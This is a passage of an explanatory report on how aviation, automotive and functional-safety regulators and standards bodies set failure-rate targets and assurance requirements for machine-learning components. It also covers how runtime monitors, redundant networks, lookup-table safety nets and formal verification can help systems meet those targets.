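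## What do regulators and standards bodies now ask of learned components?

Regulators and standards bodies have mostly left their failure-rate targets unchanged for systems that contain learned components, and are adding requirements for data, training and testing. Aviation regulators have gone furthest in asking developers to turn a network's measured errors into a probability for the safety assessment, but they keep learned components out of the most critical functions. As of December 2026, most of the relevant documents are still drafts or non-binding guidance.

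### The gaps in aviation's standards

SAE International and EUROCAE, which both write aviation standards, set up a joint committee on AI in 2019, called G-34 at SAE and WG-114 at EUROCAE. The committee's gap analysis, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE International, 2021), reviews the existing standards for aircraft and ground systems, assesses whether they suit machine learning, and outlines what a new standard would need. It is an information report, so it sets no requirements or targets.

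Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer summarise the committee's concerns in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. One is that requirements are difficult to trace into a learned model. Another is that gaps in the training data can produce unintended behaviour, which conventional checks may not find. A third is that developers describe learned models with probabilities, which engineers must reconcile with the conventional systems around them.

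### The draft standard ED-324/ARP6983

The committee is writing that new standard, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE calls ARP6983. It covers aircraft and air traffic control equipment and applies to a "machine learning constituent", meaning one or more models together with the data processing they need. For a sign detector, this might be the network and the code that prepares its camera images.

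Developers write requirements for the constituent, prepare the data, train the model and verify it. They then use the conventional standards to build the software or hardware that runs the model. Converting the model for an aircraft computer may change it slightly, so they must check that it still performs as it did after training.

*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA by SAE International and EUROCAE, describes the seventh draft of the standard. The draft bases the number of objectives on the severity of a failure's effects and doesn't set an error rate for the model. The presentation describes safety in terms of performance thresholds and acceptable error, but it also describes a deployed model as software that is either correct or incorrect. These statements are compatible only if a "correct" model is one that meets a requirement that permits errors. Under Pai's requirement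 for the sign detector, a network that misses 9% of images would be correct, although the rest of the system would still have to handle every miss.

The first edition covers only supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and the model must not keep learning in service. It excludes information security and human factors. Developers can't use it above design assurance level (DAL) C, the level for major failure conditions. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee has not yet agreed on guidance for levels A and B.

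Publication of ED-324 has slipped. SAE's first ballot, which ended in April 2025, produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee then planned to publish in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence* page still listed the document as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. A separate analysis of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, is due in June 2027.

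### EASA's concept paper

The second issue of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, describes what EASA is likely to expect of applicants until formal rules exist. EASA says a system that uses AI should pose no more risk than an equivalent conventional system, so the existing limits still apply.

The paper's main idea is "learning assurance", which extends development assurance to training. Developers must find and correct errors in the learning process so that the component meets its requirements "at a specified level of performance" and also works on data it has not seen. This definition allows the component to make some mistakes, so EASA suggests a way to carry them into the safety assessment:

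1. List the ways in which the component can fail, such as missing a sign or reporting one that isn't there.
2. Choose a measure of error that reflects the hazard, and set a threshold for it.
3. Measure the error on the data used in development, and put a bound on how much worse it could be on new data. This difference is the generalisation gap.
4. Use the measured error and the gap to estimate the probability of each kind of failure conservatively.
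5. Work out how later processing changes that probability. A rule that requires several detections, for example, removes some false alarms.
6. Look for operating conditions in which errors are unusually common, and reduce the risk there.

The calculation in the fourth step is

error on new data ≤ error on development data + generalisation gap

Suppose a network misses the sign in 3% of its training images, and the gap is at most four percentage points. The applicant would assume a miss rate of 7%, which is within Pai's limit of 10% per image. EASA warns that such figures are averages. The miss rate in snow, for example, can be much higher, so the sixth step is necessary.

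In the paper, EASA asks developers to bound the generalisation gap (objective LM-04) and, under another objective, to check that bound with separate test data. They can derive the bound from the model's complexity or from its results on data kept out of training. The second method is more practical for large networks because the classical complexity bounds are so wide. If the bound is still too large, EASA suggests constraining the training further or changing the system's design. Developers who retrain the model after a disappointing test may need a new test set.

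EASA also wants evidence that the model stays stable under small disturbances, such as sensor noise, and handles adverse conditions within its operational design domain. The system should detect inputs from outside that domain and remain safe when they occur. EASA acknowledges that this is much harder for camera images than for a few numerical readings.

The method is not yet mature. EASA says in a footnote that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is "challenging" and subject to further investigation. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) notes that no regulatory guidelines specify which tools and methods will satisfy the objectives. Two applicants could therefore calculate quite different probabilities for the same network, with no official method for deciding between them.

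### How the assurance level differs from a DO-178C level

The assurance level of a learned component depends on the worst failure condition it could contribute to, as it does for other software under DO-178C. The code that runs the network still has to meet the ordinary software objectives, but EASA replaces the tracing of weights to low-level requirements with objectives for data, training, generalisation and robustness.

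EASA's approach derives a probability from a learned component's measured performance whenever the safety assessment has to be quantitative, whereas a DO-178C level gives software no failure rate.

EASA also will not initially accept learned components that include items at DAL A or B, and it limits unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, to level D. Its reasons are that there is little operating experience with its guidance and that nobody has yet worked out an acceptable way to meet some objectives at the highest levels. For air traffic equipment, EASA excludes software assurance level 2, which the draft standard ED-324 allows, so a developer could follow the standard at that level and still have no route to approval.

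EASA also prohibits developers from lowering the level of individual items within a learned component. For example, they can't assign level D to a network inside a level C component, even if a conventional filter removes most of the network's mistakes.

These limits keep the statistical problem manageable, because testing to the target for a major failure condition takes about 300,000 failure-free hours, compared with three billion for a catastrophic one. But they also keep learned components away from most hazardous and catastrophic failure conditions. Those are the conditions that generally need a full calculation, so the numerical requirement may seldom apply. A level C component's failure probability would still matter if the component could contribute, along with other failures, to a worse outcome.

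### EASA's rulemaking proposal

EASA is now turning this guidance into rules. Its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, is dated 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). The proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which respond to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and are meant to maintain the current level of safety.

The proposal applies to what EASA calls Level 1 AI, which assists people, and Level 2 AI, which works with them under their oversight. It does not cover Level 3 AI, which acts with little or no human involvement. These levels describe how people and the system divide authority, so they are separate from assurance levels. A Level 1 system could still need a high assurance level if following its wrong advice would cause a crash.

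EASA's proposal is not yet in force. The public comment period closed in March 2026, and EASA had not responded to the comments as of September (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal, which will adapt the general requirements to areas such as aircraft and aerodromes, was also still to come.

EASA released a proposed third issue of the concept paper in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, Level 3 systems and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules or logic.

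### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects before it writes general rules. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* sets out principles but no detailed certification requirements, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues. The FAA says applicants should use existing safety processes unless these are clearly inadequate. It distinguishes "learned" models, which stay fixed after training, from "learning" models, which continue to change in service, and will at first approve only learned models. It wants to begin with low-criticality functions.

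In one early project, the equipment maker Collins Aerospace developed a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins chose it as a modest test case at DAL D, because pilots can ignore its advice. The company gave the FAA information about the network's design, operating conditions, training data and test results, and the two agreed on how to show compliance. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, regard this as proof that existing processes can accommodate machine learning. The project is good evidence of that for advisory functions at level D, but provides little evidence for a network whose mistakes could endanger the aeroplane.

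In meetings with industry, the FAA has listed characteristics it expects applicants to turn into requirements for each system. They include the model's expected error on new inputs, the statistical confidence in its output, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and how completely the data cover the valid inputs. The FAA asks for numbers but lets each project set the values, and applicants then have to show that the deployed model meets them.

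### IEC 61508 and its AI documents

The current software part of IEC 61508, from 2010, contains very little about AI. One of its tables lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction" as a technique and marks it "not recommended" from SIL 2 to SIL 4. The entry concerns software that uses AI to respond to faults while running, and was not written for components such as pedestrian detectors. A developer may still use the technique after justifying it to the assessor, so the entry is not a ban on AI, though some readers treat it as one.

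The same part has an annex on "data driven systems". These are conventional programs that engineers configure with data, such as a controller with a table of alarm limits for each plant, so they are not learned either. IEC's promised clarification on AI will come only with the third edition.

Meanwhile, developers can consult ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from January 2024. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024) observes that mature functional safety standards don't cover AI and that some explicitly forbid it. The report covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI tools that help engineers develop safety functions. It sorts AI technology into three classes:

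| Class | Can developers show that the technology is safe enough? |
|---|---|
| I | Yes, with existing functional safety standards |
| II | Not with existing standards alone, but they can identify additional methods that give the required properties |
| III | No suitable set of methods is known |

The report combines these classes with usage levels. Level A is for AI inside a safety-related system, and level B is for AI that helps to develop one. Both are subdivided by whether the AI can make decisions automatically. Level C is for AI that is outside the safety function but could affect it indirectly, and level D is for AI that is kept separate so that it cannot affect the safety function. A network that triggers emergency braking would be at level A1, while one that recommends music in the same car would be at level D if it were properly separated.

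A pedestrian detector would probably belong to class II if its developers could find adequate methods. They would treat data collection, learning and output generation as separate stages. For each stage, they would choose the properties the system needs, such as robustness, and decide how to demonstrate them.

TR 5469 assigns no failure rates to these classes and leaves the SIL bands unchanged. It extends the list of measures against systematic failures, which it describes as especially important for AI. It warns that a model which keeps learning in service gradually moves away from the behaviour engineers tested.

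A technical report cannot contain requirements, so ISO and IEC are developing a series of technical specifications, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which can. The series has separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. According to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* for the guidance part, experts in AI and functional safety are writing it together. Its scope includes all types of AI, with specific details on machine learning. Comments on the committee draft of the examples part closed on 11 April 2026, as shown in the listing for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, Part 3.

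### ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles, in December 2024. A publicly available specification (PAS) is a provisional document that ISO can issue more quickly than a full standard. ISO/PAS 8800 applies to series-production vehicles other than mopeds. It brings together, for AI systems, the safety issues covered by ISO 26262 and ISO 21448.

Developers derive safety requirements for the AI system from those for the vehicle. They then select suitable data, test the model, analyse its errors and monitor it after release. They also write an assurance argument, which explains why the evidence shows the remaining risk is acceptable. The document does not set a maximum error rate and, unlike aviation's guidance, does not exclude the most critical functions.

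The carmaker therefore has to pass down its own acceptance criterion. In the earlier example of unintended braking, the system was allowed to brake for no reason once in 100,000 hours. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour. If every false detection made the car brake, the network could make at most one false detection in 3.6 billion images, a rate far too low to demonstrate by testing. The carmaker would have to design the rest of the system so that a single false detection doesn't cause braking, and then show how often several occur together.

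### The documents compared

| Document | What it asks for | Number for the learned component | Excluded uses | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR6988/ER-022 | Nothing; identifies gaps | None | None | Published in 2021 |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Objectives for data, training and verification | Set by the developer as a performance requirement | Above DAL C; learning in service; anything but supervised learning | Draft; target date 31 December |
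| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Learning assurance and a bound on the generalisation gap | Derived from measured performance if the assessment is quantitative | DAL A and B; above D for unsupervised learning | Guidance; comments on proposed Issue 03 closed in August |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | AI assurance, human factors and ethics | Aims to maintain current safety levels | Level 3 AI | Proposal; EASA's response to comments was pending in September |
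| FAA roadmap | Evidence agreed for each project | Set for each project | Learning in service, at first | Published in 2024; not a rule |
| IEC 61508-3 | Conventional software techniques | None | AI fault correction "not recommended" from SIL 2 | 2010 edition current; replacement due in 2027 |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Classification, and methods suited to the class | None; SIL bands unchanged | No suitable methods known for class III | Published in 2024; informative only |
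| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Requirements, guidance and examples | Not settled | Not settled | In development; comments on Part 3 closed in April |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety requirements and an assurance argument | Derived by the carmaker | Mopeds | Published in 2024 |

### A target, a process level or both?

The FAA is concerned that the draft ED-324 emphasises the development process over the deployed model. Its concern is reasonable, because even a careful process doesn't establish how often a network misses a sign. Two teams could meet every level C objective and produce networks with miss rates of 1% and 5%, and they would only find the difference by measuring it.

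But whether a measured error rate can be trusted depends on the process that produced it. Suppose two teams each report a miss rate of 1% on 10,000 images. The first team kept its test images secret from the developers and sampled them from the whole operating domain. The second retrained its network several times after looking at the results, and its test set had hardly any images taken at night. Only the first team's figure is a good prediction of performance in service. Requirements for independent test data, careful labels and representative samples make an error rate believable.

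Some researchers want a stronger guarantee than either approach provides. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, argue that statistical testing alone can't satisfy EASA's objectives, because no finite test can prove that a model is correct for every possible input. They used networks to compress the large tables from which simplified collision-avoidance systems select their recommended manoeuvres. The networks reproduced at least 97% of the entries, and a small table stored the correct values for the rest, so the combined system reproduces every entry in the original table.

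This solution works very well when a complete table of right answers exists, but nobody has such a table for photographs of pedestrians. Christensen and colleagues also say that EASA requires complete correctness, but in its own text EASA asks only for a specified level of performance and explains how to estimate the probability of failure.

EASA's combination of a process level and a measured error rate is the most convincing of these positions for functions up to DAL C. At levels A and B, testers can't measure error rates as low as the targets, and EASA says there are not yet acceptable ways to meet some of the process objectives.

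## Can the surrounding system meet the target when the learned component cannot?

An unreliable component can be part of a reliable system if something else catches its errors before they cause harm. Designers can add a simpler device that takes over when a network goes wrong, combine several networks or sensors, or keep the network small enough to check completely. Each approach requires them to prove some other claim instead of a very low error rate.

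### Monitors and fallbacks

A runtime monitor checks the learned component during operation. If it detects a dangerous output, it overrides that output or switches to a fallback, such as emergency braking. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) consider mechanisms of this kind essential when learned perception is used in safety-critical systems. The arithmetic is simple:

hazard rate = rate of dangerous errors × probability that the monitor misses one

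Suppose a car's network makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours, and the company accepts one resulting accident in ten million hours. If every missed error causes an accident, the monitor may miss no more than one error in 10,000, since 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷. The fallback also has to work. If emergency braking comes too late in one case out of 100, the accident rate can't drop below 10⁻⁵ per hour, however good the monitor is.

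Splitting the target in this way saves no testing if the monitor is tested only on the network's real errors. The whole car would need 30 million hours without an accident to support 10⁻⁷ per hour at 95% confidence. A few thousand hours are enough to show that the network makes a dangerous error no more than about once in 1,000 hours, but testers need 30,000 dangerous errors, all of them caught, to support the monitor's miss rate. At one error per 1,000 hours, the network would take 30 million hours to produce them. The company therefore has to create errors artificially, for example in a simulator, and then show that they resemble the ones the network makes on the road.

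That resemblance can disappear when developers retrain the network. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, trained a network to drive in a simulated town and saved it at five stages of training. Their monitor used a laser scanner (lidar) and ordinary code to detect obstacles, and braked if the car came too close to one. They sent each version of the network on 2,400 simulated trips without the monitor, then replayed the crashes with the monitor active. The results below are for two of the versions in heavy vehicle traffic:

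| | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Share of crashes the monitor prevented | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.17 | 0.20 |

The later version drove better, but the car as a whole crashed more often. Further training had mostly removed the kinds of error that the monitor could catch. Averaged over all traffic conditions, the later version crashed 0.174 times per km with the monitor. If the monitor had stayed as effective as before, the expected rate would have been 0.107.

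The car in Terrosi and colleagues' study crashes every few kilometres, far more often than a commercial vehicle, and they offer their numbers only as proof that the effect can occur. They conclude that developers must reassess the network and monitor together after every change to the network, which is expensive for companies that retrain often.

The simulation also favoured the monitor, because the monitor could brake only in the last two seconds before a known crash. During the rest of each trip, it raised false alarms in 0.4% to 1% of cases, apparently counted per simulation step. At ten steps a second, that is about 140 to 360 false alarms an hour. A real car that braked at each one would be undrivable and probably dangerous.

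A monitor with no dangerous faults would avoid the retraining problem, because it would catch every dangerous error that any version of the network could make. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) extends the argument about a "possibly perfect" channel to monitors of this kind. The calculation then uses the chance that the monitor is imperfect instead of the chance that it misses an error. If that chance is one in 10,000, Rushby's rough estimate for level A software, the car in the example would just meet its target.

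Littlewood and Rushby developed the idea from the Sizewell B reactor. Its primary protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it was free of faults. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, and either can shut the reactor down. Littlewood and Rushby analyse unnecessary interventions separately, because a second channel that can act alone makes missed shutdowns rarer but unneeded ones more common. In *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues relax the requirement to a "quasi-perfect" channel, which may fail, but so rarely that it makes no practical difference. Neither version of the argument could apply to the lidar monitor in the simulation, which failed to prevent 24% to 46% of crashes.

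### Several networks or sensors

If two networks each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian only once in a million. Knight and Leveson showed that separately written programs don't fail independently, and the same is true of separately trained networks.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, measured the correlation ρ between two networks' errors. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the networks always fail together. If each network has a small error probability p, the definition of correlation gives

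P(both wrong) ≈ ρp + p²

Engineers would like to use the product p², but the other term is much larger unless ρ is about as small as p.

In pairs of small networks trained to recognise handwritten letters, the correlation between the two networks' errors was 0.71 when both learned from the same images. Separate training images lowered it to about 0.58, but a different architecture or starting values made hardly any difference. On small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, the correlation was about 0.74 with the same training images and 0.65 with separate ones.

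The next table applies several correlations to two networks that each fail on one input in 1,000:

| Correlation | Both networks fail | Improvement over one network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 times |
| 0.01 | 1 in 91,000 | 91 times |
| 0.24 | 1 in 4,100 | 4 times |
| 0.58 | 1 in 1,700 | 1.7 times |
| 0.71 | 1 in 1,400 | 1.4 times |

The experiments used networks that were wrong on about one letter in ten, and the correlation could be different for much better networks. But the correlation would have to be far lower for multiplying the error rates to give even a roughly correct answer.

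Adding more networks helped much less than it would have if their errors had been independent. Five networks, each wrong on about 9% of letters, were all wrong on about 4% of them, when independent errors would have coincided on fewer than one letter in 100,000. The correlation between errors was highest where the networks were most certain. For the half of the letters with the most certain answers, it was close to 1, so neither a second network nor the first one's confidence would have revealed a mistake. Some of these letters may have been mislabeled.

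Gottschalk and colleagues then tried to make the networks fail differently by penalising shared mistakes during training. A strong penalty brought the correlation below 0.3 but reduced average accuracy from 91% to about 72%. Showing each network a three-dimensional digit from a different angle worked better and gave a correlation of about 0.24. A camera, a radar and a lidar differ more than several views of one digit, so real sensors may do better still, but this experiment didn't test them.

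A different type of model may also help. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) measures how much two classifiers' mistakes overlap beyond what chance would produce. Using this measure, *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) found that conventional image classifiers made mistakes similar to one another's, while classifiers built from image generators made mistakes more like people's. Pairing the two types might therefore reduce joint failures, although the study did not test a safety system.

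A company has to prove that the correlation is low, whatever design it chooses. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that this takes about as much data as testing the pair directly. In their most favourable scenario, showing that a perception system is safer than a human driver takes 1.5 trillion labelled images. Two independent networks would reduce this to 52 million, but a correlation of only 0.01 would raise it to 37 billion.

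Redundant channels can be worthwhile even if they do not fail independently. Littlewood and Rushby note that Airbus flight control systems have flown for many years with apparently no critical failure in the parts that use differently designed software channels. Such a record builds up only after the aircraft enter service, and it is hard to convert into a failure rate.

### ASIL decomposition

Carmakers have a formal method for taking credit for redundancy, called ASIL decomposition. If two independent parts can each fulfil a safety requirement alone, Part 9 of ISO 26262 lets the carmaker develop them to lower levels than the requirement would otherwise need. The permitted combinations are:

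| Original requirement | Levels for the two parts |
|---|---|
| ASIL D | C and A, B and B, or D and QM |
| ASIL C | B and A, or C and QM |
| ASIL B | A and A, or B and QM |
| ASIL A | A and QM |

If QM counts as 0, A as 1 and so on up to 4 for D, the levels of the two parts always add up to the original level. Combining D and QM is the most attractive option for a learned component, because a conventional part then meets the full ASIL D requirement and the network needs only ordinary quality management. In the earlier example of unintended braking, a limiter developed to ASIL D could keep the braking gentle whatever the network commanded. But the limiter can't help when the network fails to detect a pedestrian. To cover that failure, the carmaker would need a conventional part that could detect pedestrians on its own.

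The carmaker also has to show that the parts are sufficiently independent, meaning that no single cause can make both fail and a failure of one can't spread to the other. Engineers look for shared sensors, power supplies, software and development errors. Two copies of the same software don't normally count as independent. Correlations like those above are strong evidence that two networks trained on similar images aren't independent either, even though they aren't exact copies.

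ASIL decomposition relaxes only the requirements on the development process. The hardware failure-rate targets still apply to the safety goal at its original ASIL. Pairing two ASIL B networks also does not guarantee any particular miss rate.

### Checking every input

Christensen and colleagues' Safety Nets store a correction for every table entry that their networks get wrong, so they don't rely on statistics. In operation, the system searches the corrections first and uses the network only if it finds no match. The tables for ACAS X, a new collision-avoidance system for aircraft, need at least 4 GiB of memory, while a typical flight management computer has about 512 MB. Christensen and colleagues tested the method on two simplified versions of ACAS X, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs and descents.

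| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Entries checked per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Entries checked in total | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Entries the networks got right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Corrections stored | About 7,500 | About 810,000 |
| Total size | 4.8 MiB | 223 MiB |

The combined system matches the reference table exactly. The developers train and test on every entry, so they don't need to estimate performance on unseen data. A less accurate network only makes the table of corrections larger.

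The guarantee covers only the listed points, and a real aircraft is almost never exactly at one, so the system rounds its measurements to the nearest point. In the version that advises turns, each angle has 41 possible values, which are 9 degrees apart if evenly spaced. Rounding could change the advice close to the boundary between "turn left" and "turn right". The original system interpolates between entries instead of rounding, so the two systems may disagree there.

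An earlier version of the method covered whole regions between the points. Christensen and colleagues describe how its developers divided the inputs into 304,000 boxes and used formal proofs to check the network throughout each box. They did this only for fixed speeds and for the moment when the aircraft are closest. In either version, zero error means only that the system agrees with the table, so the Safety Net will reproduce any bad advice in the table.

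Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full collision-avoidance standards, which cover many more situations, would need about 1.2 billion entries for each part of the system that advises turns, compared with 53,792 in their version. One evaluation took about 20 microseconds on their workstation, so checking 1.2 billion entries would take less than seven hours, but storing the corrections is likely to be harder.

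This method cannot handle camera images. Even a 28-by-28-pixel image whose pixels are only black or white has 2⁷⁸⁴ possible versions, or about 10²³⁶, and no reference table lists which of them show a pedestrian.

### Formal verification

Formal verification can cover a continuous range of inputs without testing each one. A verification tool takes a network and a property, such as "never advise 'clear of conflict' when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching". It either proves that the property holds for every input in the range or finds a counterexample. Some tools stop without an answer if the problem is too hard.

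The difficulty comes from the network's nodes, which in a common design output zero if their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. A network with 300 such nodes, like those in the Safety Net that advises turns, has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive nodes. Tools rule out most combinations without examining them, but in the worst case the work still grows exponentially with the number of nodes.

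Reluplex, the first solver of its type designed for deep networks, proved ten properties of early collision-avoidance networks with 300 nodes each. According to Christensen and colleagues, a later comparison of methods for proving such properties found no tool that could handle large networks and was also complete, meaning that it always reaches an answer. Researchers have proved only selected properties of the collision-avoidance networks, not that the networks agree with the reference table everywhere.

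Verification tools have improved since Reluplex, and developers compare them in an annual competition. The 2025 round had eight teams and 25 sets of test problems (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) again compares the tools' speed and the size of the problems they can handle.

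There is no single limit on network size, because the range of inputs matters as much as the network. The 2022 competition included an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, but only for very small changes to particular photographs. Such a proof shows that slight noise won't change the answer for one photograph, but not that the answer is right or that the network will recognise the next pedestrian. For collision avoidance, engineers can define the dangerous situation as ranges of distance, angle and speed, but nobody can write "this image contains a pedestrian" as a condition on pixel values. Engineers therefore can't state the property that a pedestrian detector would have to satisfy.

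### What can check a perception network?

All these methods need something that can recognise a wrong answer. A reactor's backup system can compare a temperature with a limit, but a monitor that could tell when a detector had missed a pedestrian would have to find pedestrians itself. Only another neural network does this well, so the monitor would be as hard to verify as the component it checks, and the two would probably fail on many of the same images.

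The monitor can have an easier task, because it doesn't need to recognise a pedestrian if it can detect that something solid is in the way. The lidar monitor in the driving simulation did this with ordinary code, but it reduced crashes by a factor of about four at most, far short of the factor of 10,000 in the example above. Engineers could build a better monitor, but it would still have to distinguish a child from a drifting plastic bag, or else brake for both.

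A monitor can also check the operating conditions instead of the network's answer. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance calculate a confidence score for a self-parking car's obstacle detector from measurements such as light, fog, rain and the car's speed, none of which requires the monitor to recognise an object. However, they learned some of the limits from simulated drives, and the resulting rules conflict. In certain light, one rule excludes any speed above about 44 km/h, while another permits speeds above 57 km/h if there is little rain. Engineers could correct such rules by hand, but even correct rules can't detect when the network misses somebody on a clear day.

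Other researchers accept that the monitor must also be a learned component. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024) describes a second model that receives the same inputs as the first and predicts how risky the first model's output is. If the risk is high, the system can switch to an alternative or restrict its operation. This can help, but the gains so far are modest. Even in the photographs that Zimmermann and colleagues' second network accepted, the detector missed 15.5% of people. A monitor that shares the detector's camera is also exposed to the same dirt and glare.

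The most convincing reply is to change the task so that a simple check is enough. An aircraft approaching a runway can compare the network's output with conventional navigation, because the runway's position is known in advance. A road vehicle has no such reference for pedestrians, but it can drive more slowly. If a car starts braking half a second after detecting an obstacle and decelerates at 6 m/s², it needs almost 80 metres to stop from 100 km/h but only about 5 metres from 20 km/h. At the lower speed, a short-range sensor and a few lines of conventional code could prevent many collisions without identifying what is ahead. Driving this slowly is practical for a campus shuttle or a parking system, but not for a car on a motorway.

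## What rates have automated vehicles been asked for, and what have they achieved?

The main rules for driverless vehicles don't set a binding accident rate. The EU's regulation gives one only as an example, and the UN rules adopted in June 2026 compare the vehicle with a careful human driver. The United States, where Waymo runs its robotaxis, had no federal regulation of this kind in March 2026, according to the law firm Sidley's review *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Waymo's cars have driven far enough to show that they are in fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would be, but not far enough to show the same for deaths.

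### The European figure

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of fully automated vehicles that work in a predefined area, drive a fixed route or park themselves. Manufacturers must show that their vehicles are free of "unreasonable risk", which means more risk than a manually driven vehicle would pose in a comparable service within the same operational design domain. Each manufacturer defines its own acceptance criterion but must consider, where the data exist, accident records, the performance of competent and careful drivers, and the state of technology.

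A footnote to this requirement, point 7.1.1 of Annex II, suggests "an indicative aggregated acceptance criteria" of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, based on EU accident data for buses, coaches, lorries and cars. It also lets manufacturers use other measures and methods. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the rules in March 2026, mainly to add requirements for automated valet parking. It did not change Annex II, so the footnote still applies.

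The European figure of one death in ten million hours is similar to the limit British regulators set in the 1960s for severe accidents from all of an aeroplane's systems together. But the European figure covers deaths from any cause in crashes involving the vehicle, including another driver's mistake.

Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, guidance from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, stress that the figure is only an example. They would compare a robotaxi with taxis and an automated shuttle with buses, ideally in the same area. They note that accident statistics mix good drivers with bad ones, and that drivers in fatal crashes are not typical of careful drivers. A manufacturer might therefore choose a stricter limit than the statistics suggest, and tighten it over time.

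An hourly limit also permits more deaths per kilometre for slower vehicles. Under the same limit, a shuttle averaging 15 km/h could cause five times as many deaths per kilometre as a lorry averaging 75 km/h.

The regulation is much more specific about individual manoeuvres. When another vehicle cuts in after being visible for at least 0.72 seconds, most automated vehicles must avoid a collision if the time to collision is more than

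v ÷ (2 × 6) + 0.1 + 0.15 seconds

Here v is the closing speed in metres per second, 6 m/s² is the braking, 0.1 seconds is the reaction time, and 0.15 seconds allows for the brakes to build up force. At a closing speed of 60 km/h, the limit is 1.64 seconds. A vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h in a town must also avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at walking pace.

Such tests can expose a poor system, but they give little information about failure rates. A vehicle that fails one cut-in out of 100 has a 74% chance of passing 30 cut-in tests in a row.

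### Three ways to estimate the remaining risk

Ciuffo and colleagues describe three ways to quantify the risk from the shortcomings that ISO 21448 covers, and they recommend combining the numbers with qualitative arguments.

One way is to simulate scenarios and weight the results by how often each scenario occurs on the road. The figures below are invented to show the calculation:

| Scenario | Times per hour | Chance of a death each time | Deaths per hour |
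|---|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in sharply | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| A pedestrian steps out from behind a van | 10⁻³ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Another car runs a red light | 10⁻⁴ | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Total | | | 8 × 10⁻⁸ |

The total is just within the European limit. If drivers in another city ran red lights twice as often, the total would rise to 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ and exceed the limit, even though the vehicle was the same.

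Simulation makes it practical to fill in the third column, since a computer can run millions of cut-ins. The second column has to come from real-road data, and the total leaves out any scenario that nobody has listed. Ciuffo and colleagues warn that the result is valid only if the scenarios are accurate and sufficiently complete, and the simulation properly models the sensors' weaknesses.

A manufacturer can also run a version of its software against recordings of whole trips and estimate how often that version would have crashed, and how badly. Engineers can pick out near misses too and vary them in simulation. This is a good way to check a new version without driving the same distance again. But the other road users in a recording can't react to what the new version does. If the new version brakes earlier than the original car did, the recorded car behind will keep coming, unless engineers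 replace it with a model of a driver. The estimated crash rate then depends partly on that model.

The remaining method uses only real driving and divides the target into parts. For example, if a fatal crash happens only when the camera and the radar both fail to detect an obstacle, the manufacturer can measure each sensor's failure rate separately.

As with pairs of networks, multiplying the two results is safe only if the sensors fail independently. Heavy rain, for example, could affect both. Ciuffo and colleagues want the manufacturer to establish from the system's design that the shortcomings are independent to "a certain degree", but they don't specify the degree.

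### The UN rules of June 2026

The UN's forum on vehicle standards adopted two parallel texts on automated driving on 24 June 2026. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) explains that UN Regulation No. 185 is for places such as the EU and Japan, where authorities approve vehicles before sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for parties to a separate agreement, including the United States, China and Canada.

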